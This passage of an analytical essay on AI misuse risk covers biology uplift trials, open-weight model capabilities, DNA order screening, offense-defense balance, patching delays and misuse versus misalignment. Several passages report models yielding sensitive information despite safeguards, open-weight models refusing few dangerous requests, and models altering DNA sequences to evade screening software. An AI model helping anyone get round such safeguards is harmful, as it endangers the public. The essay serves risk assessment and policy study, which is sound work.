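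The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage. Suppose a beginner has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan and a one in 10,000 chance of carrying out a sound plan. The overall chance is one in 100,000. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 40%, the overall chance becomes one in 25,000. Written help alone can therefore multiply the risk several times, however hard the laboratory work is, though nearly all attempts would still fail.

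### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects.

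The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the control group, so that it could not get AI help through its search engine.

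The five tasks were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus in cells, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which modeled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

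Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the control group's rate.

The secondary results suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. That result calls for some caution because it excludes the people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons. The AI group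 also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The model gives a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

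AI was least useful for assembling DNA. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the control group, but the models often gave wrong sequences and suggested the wrong supplies, so the group was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a procedure shows things that written instructions leave out. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI had helped them less, while the control group grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

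### Why the trial does not rule out uplift

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI at the low success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Experts and experienced forecasters had also overestimated both how many beginners would succeed and how much AI would help, predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

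The trial also used models from mid-2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Models have improved a great deal since, and a model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one of the participants' main obstacles. People have also had longer to learn how to use AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues say their results are not an estimate of the worst case.

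In other ways, the conditions were much easier than an attacker's. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory, materials, safety training and wages. They had simplified the DNA assembly, and nobody had to join the tasks into one project, handle a dangerous organism or keep the work secret. But an attacker could spend far longer than 156 hours. Over a year or two, the AI group's faster progress through the early steps might lead to more completed projects, or the same people might stay stuck at the same point.

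The control group's results are also somewhat worrying. More than half of these beginners learned to grow human cells with no teacher and no AI, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Five of the 76 completed the whole core sequence. Tacit skill is still a barrier, but people can evidently learn parts of it from videos and practice more easily than many had assumed.

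### Larger gains on a computer

AI helped novices much more on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tests relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had results from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

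Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so better AI can't explain much of the gap between the 4.16 in Zhang's study and the 1.42 in the laboratory. The most likely reason is that Zhang's tasks required only an answer on a screen, which a model can supply in full, while the laboratory tasks also required physical work. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices contributed little and sometimes made the results worse.

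The control groups also had different starting points. A beginner with a search engine can do little with an expert-level virology question, which leaves plenty of room for a fourfold gain, whereas Hong's control group had eight weeks to watch videos, practise and learn from failures. Zhang's study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, and another 47 who could program did the coding tasks, mostly one each. Most people on the written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so those without AI may have had little reason to struggle with questions they didn't understand.

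Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards, and these were mainly closed models.

Earlier studies asked people to write attack plans. A RAND study completed in January 2024 found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a chatbot. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 that month found only slight gains among 50 biologists and 50 students. Both studies used models far weaker than today's.

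### Where developers draw their lines

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was giving substantial help in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success. The range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task easily includes a doubling but stops just short of a tripling.

The measurements Anthropic had published by then were about planning. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a list of key steps. A trial like this cannot directly support a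 claim about the chance of a successful attack, because a plan with twice the marks is not necessarily twice as likely to work, especially if one mistake would ruin it.

Anthropic called its extra protections on Claude Opus 4 a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model does help them.

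Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. In September 2026, the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 matters more for the fear that ordinary people will gain the means of mass murder, because a lone attacker does not need a new weapon.

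Anthropic called the judgment about the higher threshold ["much less clear"](#) for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic thought that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's higher threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet.

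In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the public version of the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on biology, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

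Trained people may gain more than beginners because they already have the laboratory skill that written help can't supply. In a trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans that scored 0.64 out of 1 when they used AI and 0.37 when they used only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could not have blocked anyone running a downloaded open-weight model.

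### What open-weight models know about biology

Nearly all the trials with people have used closed models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the best recent comparison of open-weight models. The American company released the report with Beam, its first open-weight model, and gave Beam and 12 other open-weight models several tests written by the non-profit SecureBio. SecureBio had used the same tests in April 2026 on a version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 with the content filters off.

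| Test | Score that beats a typical expert | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Rare, advanced biological knowledge | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The two organisations ran the tests separately and may not have used identical versions, so differences of a few points mean little. But the best open-weight models are clearly close to a leading closed model of seven months earlier, and all 13 beat the expert score on the pathogen test. AI made Zhang's novices about four times as accurate on a set of tests that included an earlier version of this one. An open-weight model could therefore probably give much of the same help with written questions.

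Open-weight models can also do some of the design work. In one exercise, models had to divide each of ten DNA sequences into fragments that a company could make and a laboratory could rejoin. Eleven of the 13 models succeeded on all ten at least once in three attempts. A program checked the designs, and nobody made the DNA.

Reflection AI also ran a small human trial in which 20 participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans on 14 features a workable plan would need. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

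Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift, but the trial can't establish that because no group worked without AI. The scores of zero are reassuring about the typical person. However, the danger comes from exceptional people, so the one high score matters more than the average. That person may have been lucky or unusually good at using the model. A larger trial with a control group could show which, but it would not show whether the plan would work in a laboratory.

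The company mainly argued that Beam adds little to what other open-weight models already provide. Meta used the same reasoning in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which found its open-weight programming model no better at biology and chemistry than similar open models. Both conclusions concern marginal risk, not the total help open-weight models give.

Many of these models refuse so few dangerous requests that users hardly need to remove their safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models on 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. The most cautious closed models refused almost all of them, while every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Reflection AI later measured higher refusal rates on the same questions, 77.1% for Muse Glimmer and 64.6% for Beam, but ten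 of the 13 models it tested refused 35.9% or fewer.

Specialised biological models are a separate concern because some can propose new genetic or protein sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* considers attackers who use such a model to design viruses, retrain it on public data, or rank candidates by how harmful they are likely to be.

This 2025 framework recommends testing for those abilities before release. Until recently, only experts could use these tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents now let experts test far more designs, and could also help people strip the safeguards from open-weight biological models. A design still has to work in a living organism, so for now the agents mostly extend what skilled people can do.

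### Screening DNA orders

No AI company monitors someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, but that person may still have to buy DNA. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, and can deliver gene-length pieces in about a week. They have a chance to stop an attack, whichever model the attacker used, by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

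Many companies already screen orders voluntarily, but the checks can fail badly. Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple methods to disguise the orders. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 36 of them shipped multiple fragments, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's own screening consortium. Only one company spotted the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The orders were placed on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, for delivery to an office.

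Esvelt concludes in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that even companies that screen orders are easy to get past. The test showed that suppliers were a much weaker barrier than their screening policies suggested, but it did not show that a beginner could make the virus. The buyer would still have to assemble the pieces and produce infectious virus from them, and most of Hong's participants failed at comparable stages with a harmless virus.

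AI may make disguised DNA orders more common. Reflection AI tested whether open-weight models could alter a sequence so that screening software missed it while a laboratory could still recover the original. Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46.2%. The models worked against screening tools on a local computer and nobody placed an order, so the result provides little evidence about any particular supplier. Still, it makes customer checks more important, because a supplier should question a request to send DNA to an office with no laboratory, whatever the sequence looks like.

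Cost is the main argument for making screening compulsory. The Institute for Progress's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* points out that screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs as DNA gets cheaper to make. A company that skips screening can undercut careful competitors, and an attacker needs to find only one such company. Free automated screening software reduces this cost, though someone still has to follow up on suspicious orders.

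Governments have relied mostly on guidance and funding conditions to get suppliers to screen nucleic acid synthesis orders. The industry consortium introduced its screening standards in 2009, and the US health department published recommendations a year later, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). In April 2024 the White House went further with a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. At the end of that year, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law in force requiring every supplier to screen every order.

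Even universal screening would cover only people who order DNA. It would not stop someone who collects a pathogen from nature or already works with one, like Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA, so the rules would have to cover the makers of those machines.

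## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Screening DNA orders protects people whether or not the buyer has used AI. The best reply to the argument that wide access helps attackers is that defenders can use AI too. A model that anyone can download is available to hospitals, software companies and vaccine laboratories as well as would-be murderers, and far more people want to prevent harm than cause it. Giving everyone the same model might therefore make society safer.

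Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, describes a typical social media exchange in which one person warns that AI will help anyone make a bioweapon and another answers that he can ask his own AI for a vaccine. Tabarrok doubts that new technology often shifts the balance between attack and defence, partly because death rates from conflict show no long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure that balance. For instance, nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, but nobody has used one in war since 1945, so a count of deaths would miss the change.

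The answer about the vaccine also leaves out the months between having a design and vaccinating enough people. Such delays, and the benefit of giving both sides the same tool, vary greatly between kinds of harm.

### What happens when both sides get stronger

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders both invest more. They model the attacker's expected success as a function of each side's effort, then increase both efforts by the same proportion and see whether the attacker does better or worse. This approach suits AI well because a widely available model gives both sides more of the same kind of labour.

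One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples is a country building a wall along its border. If it can afford only half the wall, an invader goes round the end. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader is much worse off, although the ratio of spending hasn't changed. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, since cost was one reason the Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border.

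They expect that in many conflicts, growth will help the attacker at first and the defender later. Four conditions are enough to produce this pattern: a fully defended point holds, the defender can eventually defend every point, the attacker has gaps to use before then, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that the defender can eventually cover everything. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles, and the defender fires one interceptor at each, with an 80% chance of stopping it. On average, two missiles get through. With 100 missiles and 100 interceptors, twenty get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever close off the sky around it, because its interceptors would get in one another's way. If so, adding weapons on both sides would keep helping the attacker. They left attacks with pathogens to future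 work.

### A limited stock of software flaws

Software is closer to the border wall. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a program with N flaws, of which the attackers find A and the defenders find D. A flaw is useful to the attackers only if the defenders have missed it. If each side's finds are random and independent, the defenders miss a share (N − D)/N of whatever the attackers find. The expected number of useful flaws is therefore:

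A × (N − D) / N

Neither A nor D can exceed N, since nobody can find more flaws than exist. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

A tool that increases the number of flaws each side finds from 10 to 50 harms the public, while one that increases it from 50 to 100 greatly benefits the public. Outnumbering the attackers helps the defenders at every stage. If the defenders find ten flaws for every one the attackers find, the attackers have at most 2.5 useful flaws instead of 25. But an attacker may need only one, so even a large advantage in numbers doesn't make the program safe until the defenders have found nearly every flaw.

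The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little from searching for flaws, because they rarely find the ones attackers have found. The top of the table fits his argument, since when each side finds ten flaws out of 100, the defenders' work removes only one of the attackers' ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the best study available in 2019 supported Rescorla's claim that the overlap is small, though not conclusively.

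AI may increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that people using automated tools could find more of the same flaws than people working in their own ways, which would favour the defender. A head start would then be very valuable. Suppose defenders use a closed model to find 50 of 100 flaws, and attackers later get an open-weight model of equal ability. About 25 of the attackers' flaws would be new if their model found 50 at random, but none would be new if it found the same 50. Real models fall somewhere in between, since a model can find different flaws each time it runs.

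The formula also leaves out the new flaws that developers add as they keep changing their programs. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would be decisively favoured in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than developers add them. Whether AI makes that possible depends partly on how many mistakes it makes when it writes the code.

### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

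In the formula, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. In the row where each side finds 90 flaws, nine of the attackers' flaws still work on a fully updated computer, but all 90 work on a computer that nobody has updated.

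Developers can send out a fix within days, but organisations are often slow to install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports figures from the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US agency CISA lists as already used by attackers, down from 38%. Software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network. The data end in October 2025, before AI began to find flaws in large numbers, so AI did not cause the decline in patching.

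Over four years, defenders closed a larger share of cases within 28 days, but their backlog still grew. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts a separate case each time a flaw on CISA's list appears on a particular system. The number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. The share still open fell from about 45% to 35%, although it had been 27% a year earlier. About 9% of cases, or 47 million, had no prospect of being closed soon. The growth in the workload is hard to dismiss, but Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied the patching data and sells software for managing such flaws, so it has an interest in his conclusion that only automation can close the gap.

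AI that only finds flaws adds to this workload. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programmes that closed because they could not keep up with the reports. AI that also writes, tests and installs fixes would help much more, but a hospital can't let software restart its equipment at any hour, and some old machines no longer get fixes. The best-defended organisations may end up safer while schools, small hospitals and local governments become easier targets.

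### Harms with slower defences, or none

The fastest vaccine ever developed took much longer to produce than a software update does. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. The COVID-19 vaccine also built on years of earlier research into related viruses, and most people in the world waited until well into 2021 or later for a dose.

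AI can shorten vaccine design, but it does less to speed up clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery. Since a pathogen, unlike a vaccine, spreads on its own, more capable AI on both sides could help attackers more than defenders, at least until society has defences that work against many pathogens at once.

Cleaner indoor air is one such defence, since filters and ventilation remove airborne germs whether or not anybody has identified them. Early detection is another. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, these measures could let defenders cover every point, because they don't require a separate response to each pathogen. But somebody has to fit the filters in schools, offices and stations, and build laboratories that monitor sewage or hospital samples. This takes years and involves mostly construction and public spending, which a better language model speeds up only a little.

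The idea that defenders can use the same tools holds up less well for sexual deepfakes. A girl whose classmate has made a fake nude of her gains nothing from having the same image model. AI can help a website recognise and delete the picture, and a US law passed in 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove it after the victim asks. But nobody can recall the copies people have already saved or make her classmates forget the picture. The useful defences prevent the image from being made or limit how far it spreads.

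### The lag as time to prepare

The best closed models usually arrive before open models of similar ability, which gives defenders one advantage that attackers lack. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

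Toner distinguishes between restricting the best AI at any given time and restricting a fixed level of ability. The best models need huge computing clusters, which governments can track. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, and helping a beginner make a known pathogen requires a fixed level. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restrictions would become more intrusive and less effective.

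She therefore recommends using the buffer for work that doesn't depend on controlling access. Governments could help power grid and water supply operators rebuild their security, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For biology, she suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses. She says these are sketches and that she is not an expert in either field.

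Toner put the lag at "months or years", and the estimates from 2026 are at the short end of that range. Defenders have to find flaws and fix them before users can install the patches, so the median patching time of 43 days covers only the last step. Suppose that defenders need 45 days to search an important program with a new closed model, and that its developer needs 30 days to write and test the fixes. Adding the 43 days gives 118, just two days less than a lag of four months, or about 120 days. Since 43 days is a median, about half of the flaws would take longer. If the lag is three months, as on some recent measures, even a flaw with the median patching time would be patched after the lag had ended.

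The comparison is much worse for vaccines. The COVID-19 vaccine took more than ten months, compared with a four-month lag. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, aims to cut the time to 100 days, which would just fit within the lag. But the lag starts when a closed model becomes capable, whereas work on a specific vaccine can't start until scientists have identified the pathogen, probably after the attack. In biology, the lag is therefore useful mainly as time to build general defences, and four months isn't nearly enough for that.

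Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability for a limited time and by forecasting it sooner, so that preparation can start earlier. In spring 2025 she judged that the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help. Governments therefore had far more than four months to prepare. Yet by the end of the year, governments on both sides of the Atlantic had not made DNA screening compulsory, though it was one of the simplest measures on her list. So far, failure to use the available time has been at least as serious a problem as having too little of it.

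Toner doubts that the strategy would work if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived together. Somebody could also find a technique that makes models already on people's computers much more dangerous, in which case there might be no buffer.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner in rejecting restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent shocks from causing harm and to limit any harm that occurs. They think a model is a bad place to stop misuse because it usually lacks the context. A model that writes a persuasive email can't determine whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people from a fraudulent email regardless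 of which model, if any, wrote it.

They also consider restrictions brittle. If safety depends on keeping capable models in a few hands, one leak or one cheaper training method can undo it, and the public will have few other defences. Restrictions would also keep good tools from defenders and concentrate power in the companies allowed to build them. Many resilience measures, by contrast, are worth having even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated. Better pandemic preparation, for example, would save lives in a natural outbreak.

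In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify unusual government powers. They argue that restricting access gains a few months at most unless governments also control open-weight models, and that each new capability would create pressure for stricter control. They cite the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals, but it became the basis of online banking and shopping.

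Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches for flaws automatically. Such programs have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mostly tools of defence. This is good evidence that a dangerous-looking tool can help defenders more than attackers, but weaker evidence about current AI. Those programs mostly found flaws, and a skilled person still had to write the exploit, whereas GLM-5.3 can do both. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition to the internet was painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They also allow that limited restrictions might help in the short run.

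They also argue that defences against ordinary bioterrorism will work against AI-assisted bioterrorism. That is true of any single attempt, but a defence that stops 90% of attempts lets one attack through if there are ten attempts and ten through if there are 100. If AI increases the number of competent attempts, defences have to improve to keep the harm at the same level.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies and private bodies. The US government does this badly, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, which depends on governments building these defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on capability, which seems more prudent while so little work on resilience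 has been done.

### When one failure is too many

Resilience suits harms from which a society can recover. A company can restore its files after a ransomware attack and learn from the experience. Resilience is less suited to a pathogen that could kill billions of people, as in Bostrom's example of a moderately easy biological weapon, because there might be no survivors to learn from it.

Bostrom argues that partial measures do little against threats of this kind, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology. It might take one or 10,000, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That range covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, halving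 the attackers cuts the risk by only 5 to 10%, which matches Bostrom's estimate. The same reasoning applies to a defence that stops half of all attempts, but not to ransomware or deepfakes, where halving the attacks roughly halves the harm.

If even one attack would be intolerable, that is also a reason not to rely on restricted access, because one stolen file or one uncooperative country could put a dangerous model online permanently. Defenders would therefore need a way to stop people who already have the means to attack.

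Bostrom's answer is preventive policing so effective that a state can intercept almost anybody who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Encryption would not hide a plan, because the cameras would record what people typed. Bostrom calculates that watching everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

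A system for detecting plotters would also have to cope with false alarms. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, is planning mass murder, and the system catches them all but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that the public might accept imprisoning that many innocent people per plotter after the destruction of a few cities, but this would be very hard to justify before any such disaster.

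The harm to liberty goes well beyond mistaken arrests. Bostrom acknowledges that such a surveillance system could protect a dictatorship from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs or ways of life. People might stop saying anything controversial if they knew that everything they said was recorded. It would also need to cover every country, since a single state that refused to watch its citizens could shelter the one attacker the system needed to stop. That would probably require some global authority, and if the wrong people captured it, their opponents might have no country outside its control.

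Bostrom points out that a government that waits for a specific danger to appear might have only days or hours of warning, while building a surveillance system would take years. It could instead build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch the system on. He also argues that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a more brutal version in a crisis. As safeguards, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone can use the system, and hiding people's identities until an investigation needs them. But these safeguards depend on institutions that a determined government could take over, and nobody has tested the safeguards on anything like this scale.

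Bostrom does not judge whether, overall, the protection would be worth these dangers. He also proposes much narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. These would affect far fewer people, but they would protect only against threats somebody has foreseen, and they would not stop an attack on a hospital's computers.

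## Whether human malice or the machine's own goals is the greater danger

Better defences against malicious people would not remove the danger of misalignment, which is the danger that an AI system will pursue goals its developers and users did not want. In Bostrom's example, somebody tells a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into raw material, including what people need to live.

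Some writers think misalignment gets too much attention, because malicious people already exist and a machine with dangerous goals may never exist. Their two main arguments are about timing and numbers.

### Harmful use comes first

The 2022 essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that humanity will have to survive people's misuse of AI before it can face a misaligned superhuman machine. Its reasoning is that AI improves step by step, and each advance soon spreads from a research group to everybody else. Many people will therefore have a very capable but not quite superhuman system before anyone builds a superhuman one, and some of them will use it for harm, as they did with Stable Diffusion.

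The essay responded to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most work, arrived by 2070. The essay argues that this figure makes sense only if humanity has already survived deliberate misuse. In the discussion below the essay, its author puts the overall risk from misalignment at well below 5%, because misuse might cause a catastrophe first, work against misuse might also solve most of the alignment problem, or misuse might prove so hard to prevent that AI research slows or stops.

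The possibility that misuse ends civilisation first can't by itself lower the risk from misalignment from 15% to below 5%. That would require the chance of surviving misuse to be less than one in three. If misuse had a 10% chance of doing so, the risk from misalignment would fall only to 13.5%, which is still larger than the risk from misuse.

One commenter on the essay objects that harm from weaker systems can pre-empt the later danger only if that harm is itself existential. Fraud, ransomware and sexual deepfakes hurt many people, but they don't destroy the world, so the later danger remains. The author answers with the example of someone who tells every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, which would surely go wrong at least a little sooner than an innocent request. According to another comment, however, this would happen so close to the ordinary misalignment danger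 that preventing it would gain little extra time.

Biology is the most likely exception, because someone could in principle make a pathogen that ends civilisation with help from a model far below superhuman ability. The argument from timing is therefore about as strong as the evidence that AI can help people make such a pathogen, and most of that evidence concerns written work.

The essay's other hope is that an AI which refuses harmful commands from a cunning adversary would almost certainly not cause harm by accident. A commenter replies that this combines two tasks: preventing the AI from doing harm of its own accord, whoever is in charge, and preventing people with bad intentions from commanding it. Banning a criminal's account does nothing for the first task, but some measures serve both. For example, a DNA supplier that checks its orders would stop a dangerous order whether a person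 or a machine placed it.

### One more dangerous actor

Sotos argues from numbers. A superintelligence, he says, would join a long list of people who can already end civilisation, and one more name makes little difference to a long list. His survival formula, which gives the median time until one of N capable actors ends civilisation, shows how little. If the machine has the same yearly probability P as everyone else, N becomes N + 1, and the loss in median survival is the old median minus the new one:

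ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) − ln(0.5) / ((N + 1) × ln(1 − P))

Over a common denominator, the numerators differ by (N + 1) − N, which is 1, so this simplifies to:

ln(0.5) / (N × (N + 1) × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 people at one in a million, the loss is 0.077 years, or 28 days out of 231 years. With 30,000 people, it is less than seven hours. Multiplying the number of people by ten cuts the loss to about a hundredth, because N appears twice in the denominator.

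Sotos allows that a superintelligence might be much more dangerous than a molecular biologist. A machine with 100 times the usual P counts as 100 extra people, which shortens the median from 231 years to 224. He also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which counts as 50,000 extra people. By his formula, that shortens the median from 231 years to about 13. The machine would account for about 94% of the yearly risk, and the 3,000 people for the rest.

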